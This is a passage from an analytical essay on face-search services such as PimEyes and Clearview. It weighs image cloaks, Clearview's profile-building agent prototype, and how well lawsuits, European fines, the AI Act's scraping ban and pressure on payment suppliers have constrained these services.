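The program usually can't inspect the network that PimEyes or Clearview uses, so it designs the cloak against freely available networks and relies on other networks making similar mistakes.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Protego*, tested a cloak on 20 celebrities in a gallery of tens of thousands of pictures. Without cloaks, a search retrieved about 72% of a celebrity's pictures. It retrieved about 1% when only the searcher's photograph or only the celebrity's gallery pictures were cloaked, and 18% when both were. Both could easily be cloaked if a stalker searched with a copy of a cloaked profile picture. Earlier cloaks did much worse in that case because they changed all of a person's pictures in a similar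 way, so the pictures still matched one another.

Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, found that many published tests overstated how well cloaks work. The tests shrank the whole photograph and fed it to the network. Real systems find the face, rotate and scale it so that the eyes and mouth are in standard positions, and crop away the rest. These steps change how the software samples the pixels, which can ruin the cloak's carefully designed pattern.

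Parlayıcı and colleagues ran the same cloaked pictures through both procedures, using three modern recognisers that the cloaks had not been designed against.

| Cloak | Pictures protected in the usual test | Pictures protected with realistic processing |
|---|---|---|
| Simple method | 41% | 2% |
| Simple method, redesigned for realistic processing | 57% | 47% |
| Stronger method | 76% | 35% |
| Stronger method, redesigned for realistic processing | 93% | 84% |

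Cloaks also worked poorly against commercial services. Two sets that protected 100% and 72% of pictures in the usual test protected only 18% and 8% against Amazon's Rekognition.

The redesigned cloaks are an improvement, but a cloak has to work against every service a searcher might try. If the best one in the table protected a picture from each service 84% of the time, independently, it would protect the picture from all four of four services 50% of the time and from all ten of ten services 17% of the time. In practice, a cloak that works against one service is more likely to work against another, so the decline should be slower. But the overall protection rate can't exceed the rate against the hardest service, and each new supplier's service may be the hardest yet.

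Cloaks also don't protect old pictures or those that friends and employers post. A company that has copied a cloaked picture can try again with a better recogniser years later, and the person in the picture can't change the company's copy.

The cloaking program Fawkes had nearly a million downloads soon after its release, but Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues (2026) report in *AuraMask* that few people regularly cloak the photographs they share, partly because the changes are visible and unflattering. Their own cloaks imitate popular Instagram filters, and participants in their 630-person study found these more acceptable than earlier cloaks. This could increase use, but it would not solve the problem of many recognisers.

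### From a match to a profile

Clearview has built a prototype that could make each search much more revealing. After a police officer runs a face search, an AI agent called InquiryIQ can search the web, read pages and run further face searches on the photographs it finds. It then assembles a "Candidate Graph" of possible identities, associates, addresses, phone numbers, employers, aliases, social media accounts and arrest histories, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*.

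Clearview told WIRED that it had never offered InquiryIQ to customers, that no police force had used it, and that it had no current plans to release it "in its current form". This does not rule out releasing a revised version. The company has had the idea since at least 2020, when it applied for a patent on a system that would retrieve a person's name, address and phone number after a face match.

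In 2022, Clearview said that its product returned only pictures and links, and that investigators had to do the rest of the research themselves. If a search takes five seconds and that research takes an hour, making the search instant would save almost no time. If an AI agent did the research in one minute, an investigator could profile about 55 people in the time one used to take.

Errors could also multiply. Gulf News' *Clearview tests tool that can find possible addresses, employers, aliases, social accounts* warns that a single wrong link could produce a convincing profile with false conclusions. If each link has a 5% chance of being wrong, a profile with ten independent links has about a 40% chance of containing at least one wrong link. InquiryIQ's interface displays a warning that some information may be inaccurate, and Clearview expects investigators to attest that they have checked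 what they accept. Biometric Update notes that a proper audit would also need a record of the pages the agent read, the extra face searches it ran and the candidates it rejected.

InquiryIQ could add more harm than another website like PimEyes, even though it would add no new supplier and, at first, would not let more members of the public search. This is because it removes the work that limits how many people an investigator can look into. A public version would not be hard to build, since the Harvard students used a language model with PimEyes for a similar purpose.

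### What to measure

Researchers could measure how much coverage a new service adds by recruiting several hundred volunteers, some with many pictures online and some with few, and searching for them on every existing service. When a new service opened, they would search for the same volunteers there and count those whom no other service had found. If these were just 2% of the volunteers, the new service would have added little coverage.

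They would also need to know where a new service's customers came from. If it gained 100,000 customers and 90,000 of them had switched from a competitor, it would have added only 10,000 people who search for faces. A customer survey could give a rough answer, and search totals from each company would give a better one.

Abuse is harder to count, but the companies have some of the necessary data. In a second letter to PimEyes, in October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn (2025) asked for a year of enforcement figures by type of abuse, and for the share of misuse that the company had detected itself rather than learned about from others. PimEyes could make these figures much more useful by adding the number of cases that it both detected itself and heard about from others.

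Suppose the company detected 300 cases and outsiders reported 60, including 6 that the company had also detected. The company would then have caught a tenth of the cases outsiders reported, and if it caught the same share of all cases, the total would be about 3,000. That estimate would be too low if many victims never found out and their stalkers also escaped the company's checks.

The best test would follow the same kind of harm through several launches. Organisations that help stalking victims could ask how the stalker found the victim and which face search service, if any, the stalker used. If harm levels off, cases should jump after the first public tool and barely rise after later ones. If each supplier adds about as much as the last, cases should rise by a similar amount each time. Smart glasses would make a particularly good test if their maker turned on the feature that names people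 in one country a year before another. Researchers would need to separate stalkers who had switched from PimEyes from those who had never searched for a face before.

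## Whether rules that bind every developer work better

One firm's refusal achieves less as more developers become able to release face search. A law that binds all of them avoids this problem, at least in theory. In the constant-rate model, a law that halves every developer's rate doubles the average wait for a first release, however many developers there are. With ten developers at 0.1 a year each, the law adds a year, compared with about 40 days if one developer abstains. With a hundred developers at the same rate, it adds about five weeks, compared with about nine hours if one abstains.

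A law can also remove the reward for releasing alone. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's game, going ahead gains a player 1 point over holding back if the rival holds back, and 2 points if the rival goes ahead too. A penalty above 1 makes restraint the better choice when the rival holds back, and a penalty above 2 makes it better whatever the rival does. But developers respond to the penalty they expect to pay, so if the state collects only one fine in ten, the fine has to be above 20 to make restraint better in both cases.

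Unlike the principle of conformity, a law doesn't depend on the most eager developer choosing to follow it, but it does have to cover that developer. In the earlier example of one eager firm and nine reluctant rivals, a law that stopped all nine rivals but not the eager firm would lengthen the average wait to only 2 years, while one that stopped only the eager firm would lengthen it to 2.2 years.

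Clearview and PimEyes were the eager firms in face search, so the best test of common rules is what those rules did to them.

### Illinois lets people sue

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires companies to get people's consent before collecting their faceprints. Anyone whose faceprint a company takes unlawfully can sue without waiting for a regulator. Hamilton (2026) explains in *In re Clearview AI*, a federal appeals court ruling, that a court can award $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, add legal costs, and order the company to stop. If Clearview owed $1,000 to each of a million Illinois residents, the total would be $1 billion, more than four times the company's value in January 2024.

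The ACLU and several other groups sued Clearview under this law in May 2020. They asked the court to stop the company rather than award damages. Clearview argued that Illinois courts had no power over it, but the judge refused to dismiss the case, and the two sides settled in May 2022. The table gives the main limits from the Circuit Court of Cook County's *Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc* (2022).

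| Customer | Can Clearview give it access? | How long the limit lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies and individuals in the United States | Only if it complies with BIPA or one of the law's exemptions applies | Permanently, unless the law changes |
| Officials acting outside their official duties | No | Permanently, unless the law changes |
| Illinois police and other state and local agencies | No | Until May 2027 |
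| Private companies in Illinois | No, even under an exemption | Until May 2027 |
| Federal agencies, agencies of other states, and their contractors | Yes | No limit |

Other terms were weaker than they sound. Clearview agreed to delete the faceprints it had made before it stopped serving private customers, but the ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* allowed it to make them again from the same photographs. The plaintiffs acknowledged that it would do so or already had. Clearview also promised to filter out Illinois photographs, but the filter covers only those whose data records an Illinois location. The company paid $250,000 towards the plaintiffs' legal costs and $50,000 to advertise an opt-out for Illinois residents.

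The valuable part of the settlement was the ban on serving private customers. Clearview had already stopped serving them by the time it signed, but it could have reversed that decision. The settlement turned the decision into a legal duty, which is a real improvement on unilateral restraint, although only the parties can enforce it in court.

### A company too poor to pay

Individuals also sued Clearview for money in class actions on behalf of everyone in its gallery. In the first round of talks, they wanted a large cash payment that Clearview couldn't afford. The mediator, a retired judge, later attested that the company could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars. Schaack (2025), in *Injury Equity*, calls such companies "functionally judgment-proof", meaning a plaintiff can win in court and still collect little or nothing.

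So the lawyers agreed on a share of the company. If Clearview were sold or went public, the class would receive the value of a 23% stake, worth about $52 million at the January 2024 valuation. The person overseeing the settlement could instead sell the stake or demand 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement's approval. Split evenly among 100 million people, $52 million would be about 50 cents each, before lawyers' fees.

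Two objectors complained that this made the victims' payment depend on the growth of the business they had sued to stop. The settlement also placed no new limits on what Clearview could do. Hamilton accepted both features but threw out the settlement in July 2026 because nobody had separately represented the people who would have received the least. Each Illinois resident would have received ten shares of the money, residents of California, New York and Virginia five each, and everyone else one. The case went back to the lower court.

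The lawsuits probably hurt Clearview even though they didn't produce a payment. According to a court memo quoted in Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years*, the company depended on investors and government contracts, which "had dried up during the litigation". A start-up considering the same business would have to expect years of similar trouble, and a common rule should impose that sort of burden on every entrant.

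BIPA also has effects beyond Illinois because, according to Lupa.cz, one state's faces are hard to separate from everyone else's, so it's easier for a company to change its practices everywhere. But plaintiffs can't enforce it against every company. *Class Action Claims Clarifai ‘Harvested,’ Built Database of OKCupid Users’ Profile Pictures* reports that in 2021 a federal judge dismissed a BIPA case against the AI company Clarifai over faceprints from the dating site OkCupid, because the plaintiff hadn't adequately alleged that Clarifai targeted Illinois.

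### European fines

Europe's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), bars companies from processing faceprints that identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Regulators decided that Clearview had no legal basis for its gallery and imposed large penalties.

| Country | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million in 2022 |
| Greece | €20 million in 2022 |
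| France | €20 million in October 2022, then €5.2 million in April 2023 |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million in May 2022, under appeal |
| Netherlands | About €30 million in 2024 |

The second French penalty was for failing to comply with the first decision. Clubic reports that Clearview had argued that the GDPR didn't apply because the company had no business or customers in France.

Together these penalties come to roughly €100 million, about half of Clearview's value in early 2024. Reports in November 2025 found no evidence that Clearview had paid any of them, according to Lupa.cz. The company has no office, staff or bank account in the European Union that regulators could pursue, and no treaty requires American courts to enforce European privacy fines. Italy and Greece tried to deliver their decisions through their consulates in New York and failed.

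The fines did not stop Clearview from collecting images of Europeans' faces, but they may have kept it from opening a business in Europe, because regulators could seize any office or bank account it had there.

Because fines had failed, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in Vienna in October 2025. Austrian law allows up to a year in prison for some privacy violations. According to Lupa.cz, the managers could be arrested if they travelled to the European Union. Criminal penalties can work even if Clearview has no money in Europe, but prosecutors would have to take up the case.

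### The British case

The British dispute is about whether the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had any power over Clearview. Britain's version of the GDPR covers a foreign company if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the country. In 2022 the ICO fined Clearview and ordered it to delete British residents' data. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the ICO lacked jurisdiction, because Clearview served foreign police and security agencies.

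A higher tribunal overturned that decision in October 2025. In *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc*, Williams, Church and Butler (2025) held that software can monitor behaviour by collecting and sorting pictures for later use, even if no one is watching. They also held that the law covers a company whose work relates to monitoring by its customers, and that a private company is not exempt merely because those customers are foreign governments.

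The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) explains that the case then had to return to the first tribunal, which has not yet decided whether the fine and the order were justified. But Clearview got permission to appeal again, and the Court of Appeal began a three-day hearing on 19 October 2026. Rijo (2026) notes in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* that if the court finds that Clearview itself monitors people, the company loses regardless of its customers' status.

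Clearview told the court that the deletion order would put it out of business, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. The company may be exaggerating because it is fighting a case, but the claim is somewhat plausible. Few photographs record the subject's nationality, so Clearview may have no reliable way to remove only British residents. An order to delete faces could therefore threaten a gallery far more than a £7.5 million fine, if someone can enforce it.

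The higher tribunal's reasoning would also help against face-search sites that are open to the public, such as PimEyes. If a customer uses PimEyes to keep track of a woman in Leeds, the site's work plausibly relates to monitoring her, even if PimEyes never looks at the results.

### The ban on scraping

The European Union's AI Act has, since 2 February 2025, banned AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or surveillance cameras. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

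The ban probably has the right target, because galleries are much harder to replace than recognition models. It also allows useful tools that search only people who have agreed to take part.

Enforcement has been slow. *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* remarks that the ban reads as if it were written with PimEyes in mind, yet Germany had no agency to enforce it when it took effect. The government gave the job to the Federal Network Agency only in the summer of 2026, about a year and a half later. PimEyes was still selling subscriptions to Germans that October.

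A new competitor also entered the market 13 months after the ban took effect. *Eyematch.ai Launches Facial Recognition Search Platform*, a company press release from Singapore, announced a face search service for users worldwide in March 2026. The release doesn't explain how the company gathered its pictures, so it doesn't prove a violation, but the company clearly still thought the business could succeed despite the ban.

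The fines also give the weakest deterrent to small companies, the kind that has released face search to the public. Large companies face whichever maximum is higher, while small ones face whichever is lower, which makes sense as protection for ordinary start-ups. For Meta, 7% of its 2024 revenue would be more than $11 billion. For a small company with a turnover of €10 million, the maximum would be €700,000.

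### PimEyes keeps moving

According to Lupa.cz, BIPA worked better than the GDPR because it lets individuals sue for fixed sums without waiting for a regulator. That probably helped, but Clearview is also a New York company, within easy reach of American courts, so it is hard to tell whether Illinois had a better law or just a defendant that was easier to sue. PimEyes began in Poland, so it could have been a similarly accessible target for European regulators.

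Matthias Marx, a spokesman for the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, complained about PimEyes to Hamburg's data protection authority in July 2020, when the company was still Polish. By May 2021 its privacy policy named a company in the Seychelles, according to *Gesichtserkennung* (2021) by LfDI Baden-Württemberg, another German regulator. In the same document, the regulator announced its own proceedings and gave PimEyes four weeks to explain itself. PimEyes's next owner, Giorgi Gobronidze, rented an office in Tbilisi, Georgia, according to Star Tribune's *A face search engine anyone can use is alarmingly accurate*. The company has since given addresses in Belize and Dubai.

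The moves left regulators arguing about which of them was responsible. According to a case log kept by noyb, which supports Marx, Hamburg said in August 2022 that it couldn't enforce a decision. It also said the Polish regulator could act only if PimEyes still had an establishment in Poland. The following year noyb sent Hamburg details from the Polish company register, including an address PimEyes had used, where related companies were still registered.

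The Hamburg authority closed the case in November 2025, more than five years after the complaint, because it suspected it could not enforce any measures, according to Kantorkel's *No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance* (2026). noyb's *No action taken against PimEyes* says the authority considered PimEyes's conduct unlawful but sent the company only an information letter. Marx sued the authority in April 2026. PimEyes describes itself as "GDPR Compliant" on its home page, *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search*.

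PimEyes can block a country when it wants to. Michigan Public (2023) reports that the company blocks 27 countries, including Iran, China and Russia, but PimEyes did not give privacy law as its reason.

PimEyes's privacy policy referred to BIPA and claimed that the company offered no services in Illinois and had taken every possible technical measure to block data linked to the state. No European regulator seems to have obtained even that assurance. But in April 2023, prosecutors opened the site on a computer and a phone in Illinois, searched for three local public figures and one private citizen, and found all four, according to the Cook County State's Attorney's *Data Privacy Alert* (2024).

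Five Illinois residents sued that year. Their complaint, summarised in the AI Incident Database, named six companies and three people, including Gobronidze. The number of defendants suggests how hard it is to work out whom to sue.

BIPA therefore did much less to PimEyes than to Clearview, which suggests that a company's location matters at least as much as the design of the law. Europe's failure to stop PimEyes is harder to interpret. Regulators there mostly wrote letters, so the company's survival is weak evidence that it could withstand a serious attempt to shut it down. Acting faster would have helped a great deal, because an order issued in the autumn of 2020 might have reached the company before it left Poland.

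### Pressure through suppliers

Even a company that moves from country to country needs pictures to copy, computers to run its software and a way to take payments. Other firms control these, and some of those firms are large, visible and easy to sue.

Websites were the first to try to stop Clearview. After The New York Times exposed the company in January 2020, Twitter, Google, YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and the payment app Venmo sent letters telling it to stop copying their users' pictures. Clearview's founder replied that the company had a constitutional right to use public information. The letters failed to stop the collection, since Clearview's gallery now holds more than 70 billion images, according to Biometric Update.

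A letter telling a company to stop scraping has little force unless the sender could win in court, and American law on scraping is uncertain. In 2022, in a case between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, a federal appeals court found that copying public web pages probably doesn't break the main federal law against hacking. LinkedIn later won a ruling that hiQ had broken its terms of use, so websites have some legal options. Technical limits may work better, such as requiring visitors to log in and blocking accounts that open thousands of profiles an hour. These limits make copying slower and more expensive for every newcomer, but Clearview keeps the pictures it already has.

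In February 2020, Apple disabled the developer account that Clearview had used to distribute its iPhone app outside the App Store. This inconvenienced police officers, but they could still search through a web browser. App stores have even less influence over PimEyes, because it is a website. They would have far more influence over smart glasses, which depend on a companion app.

Payments look like the most promising point of control, because PimEyes relies on monthly subscriptions. One payment processor's refusal achieves almost nothing if a company can choose among twenty, but most of those processors depend on Visa and Mastercard, so a refusal by the two networks is harder to get around. In December 2020 both networks stopped accepting payments on Pornhub after reports of abusive videos, and within days the site suspended all videos from unverified users. Pornhub is much larger than PimEyes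 and also had advertising income, so such a decision would presumably hurt PimEyes at least as much. PimEyes could accept cryptocurrency, but many casual customers would not pay that way.

European regulators don't appear to have used this route against PimEyes. noyb argues that Hamburg could freeze the company's funds in Europe, require its service providers to delete data, or act against Gobronidze personally. Regulators could start with Google, whose tool for managing tracking code loads on PimEyes's home page, or Transaction Cloud, one of the companies in the Illinois lawsuit, which appears to handle online payments. Losing Google's tool would hardly hurt PimEyes, but losing its card payments and its servers in the same month could force it to close.

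Unlike someone who already has a copy of a withdrawn training set, PimEyes needs its suppliers every day.

### Whether rules favour the least accountable

Large companies have paid far more than small ones in lawsuits over face recognition. Under BIPA, Facebook settled for $650 million, Google for $100 million, TikTok for $92 million and Snap for $35 million, according to Hamilton. None of them had released a tool for identifying strangers.

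Large companies also attract opposition earlier. The day The New York Times revealed Meta's plan to put face recognition in its glasses, the privacy group EPIC (2026) announced that it had written to the FTC and nine states urging them to stop the feature before launch. A lawsuit followed in September. By contrast, Hamburg took more than five years to close a complaint about a service that anyone could already use.

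Such rules may leave the market to companies nobody can find. For *How 9 facial recognition services handle images, disclose ownership, and more*, Silverman (2025) sent questions to nine online face search services, and only three responded. Some would not say who owned them, and one was based in Iran. An opt-out form on a site with an unknown owner is unlikely to help a victim much, and a user who uploads a photograph to the Iranian service may be giving it to people with ties to the government.

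Still, rules can do good even if some customers move to a worse service. Suppose regulators close a site, a share s of its customers move to another one, and each of them does k times as much harm there. Total harm falls as long as

s × k < 1.

If half the customers move, the new site would have to be more than twice as harmful per customer to outweigh the benefit. A more obscure service with a smaller gallery would probably find fewer people, which makes k smaller, but missing safeguards and leaked uploads make k larger. The value of s is likely to be low for curious users, since many would not bother to look for a replacement, but it could be close to 1 for determined stalkers.

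It also isn't clear that the rules created these obscure services, which may have opened anyway because face search became cheap to sell. Strict rules for large companies still seem worthwhile, because a feature on Meta's glasses could reach far more people than all nine services together.

A ban on scraping also raises costs for newcomers, while companies that collected face images earlier keep their advantage. Unless regulators order those images deleted, the ban partly protects PimEyes and Clearview from competition.

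### What the limit on Clearview achieved

The best argument for binding rules is that the public still can't use Clearview. Its private customers once included the department store Macy's. According to Biometric Update, Clearview's lawyer told the Court of Appeal in October 2026 that 190 of its 236 clients were police, federal investigative or military bodies, and that the rest worked in law enforcement or national security.

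The limit on Clearview is still useful despite PimEyes's release, because Clearview's gallery is more than twenty times the size of PimEyes's and includes social media, which PimEyes's does not. Someone whose only photographs are on Instagram is much harder for a stalker to find than they would be if Clearview sold subscriptions to the public.

It is less certain how much of this the court order caused. Police work pays well, and Clearview might have chosen to concentrate on it anyway. But it had sought private customers before the lawsuits, so it probably would have kept at least some. The order also binds any future owner, whereas a promise by the current managers would not.

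The limit did nothing to reduce official power. In February 2026 the American border agency sought 15 Clearview licences for intelligence staff, partly for what it called "strategic counter-network analysis", according to Biometric Update. The 2022 order is a considerable success for people who mainly fear stalkers, but it offers little to those who mainly fear the government. Its only serious restriction on official use was a temporary ban covering state and local police in Illinois, which left federal agents free to search.

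The order also binds only one company. BIPA can deter others from copying Clearview's early business, but a competitor outside the reach of American courts could still sell a similar gallery to the public.

### Evidence that could decide it

Researchers could test the effect of the Illinois police ban, which ends in May 2027, by comparing purchasing records from Illinois police departments with those of similar departments in neighbouring states before and after that date. If Illinois departments bought other face search tools during the ban, it mostly moved their business to other vendors. If they bought nothing similar and then signed up with Clearview within months of the ban ending, it held back use while it lasted.

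The Cook County test of PimEyes was too small to show whether BIPA affected the site's results. A better version would recruit 200 volunteers in Illinois and 200 in a state without a biometric privacy law, match them by age and number of online photographs, and search for them all. If PimEyes found 70% of one group and 68% of the other, its promise to block Illinois data would have had almost no effect. If it found only 30% of the Illinois group but still 68% of the other, even a company with no American office would have responded to the threat of lawsuits.

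For Europe, a serious attempt to cut off PimEyes's money and servers would be the most informative event. If Marx wins in Hamburg, the authority would have to reconsider the complaint and might have to make that attempt. Researchers could then track how many Germans paid for any face search service, including new ones, over the following year. A lasting fall of 80% would be strong evidence that common rules can work even against a company that keeps moving. If PimEyes returned under another name within a month and kept most of its customers, the case for such rules would rest mainly on their effect on large companies and on firms like Clearview that courts can reach.
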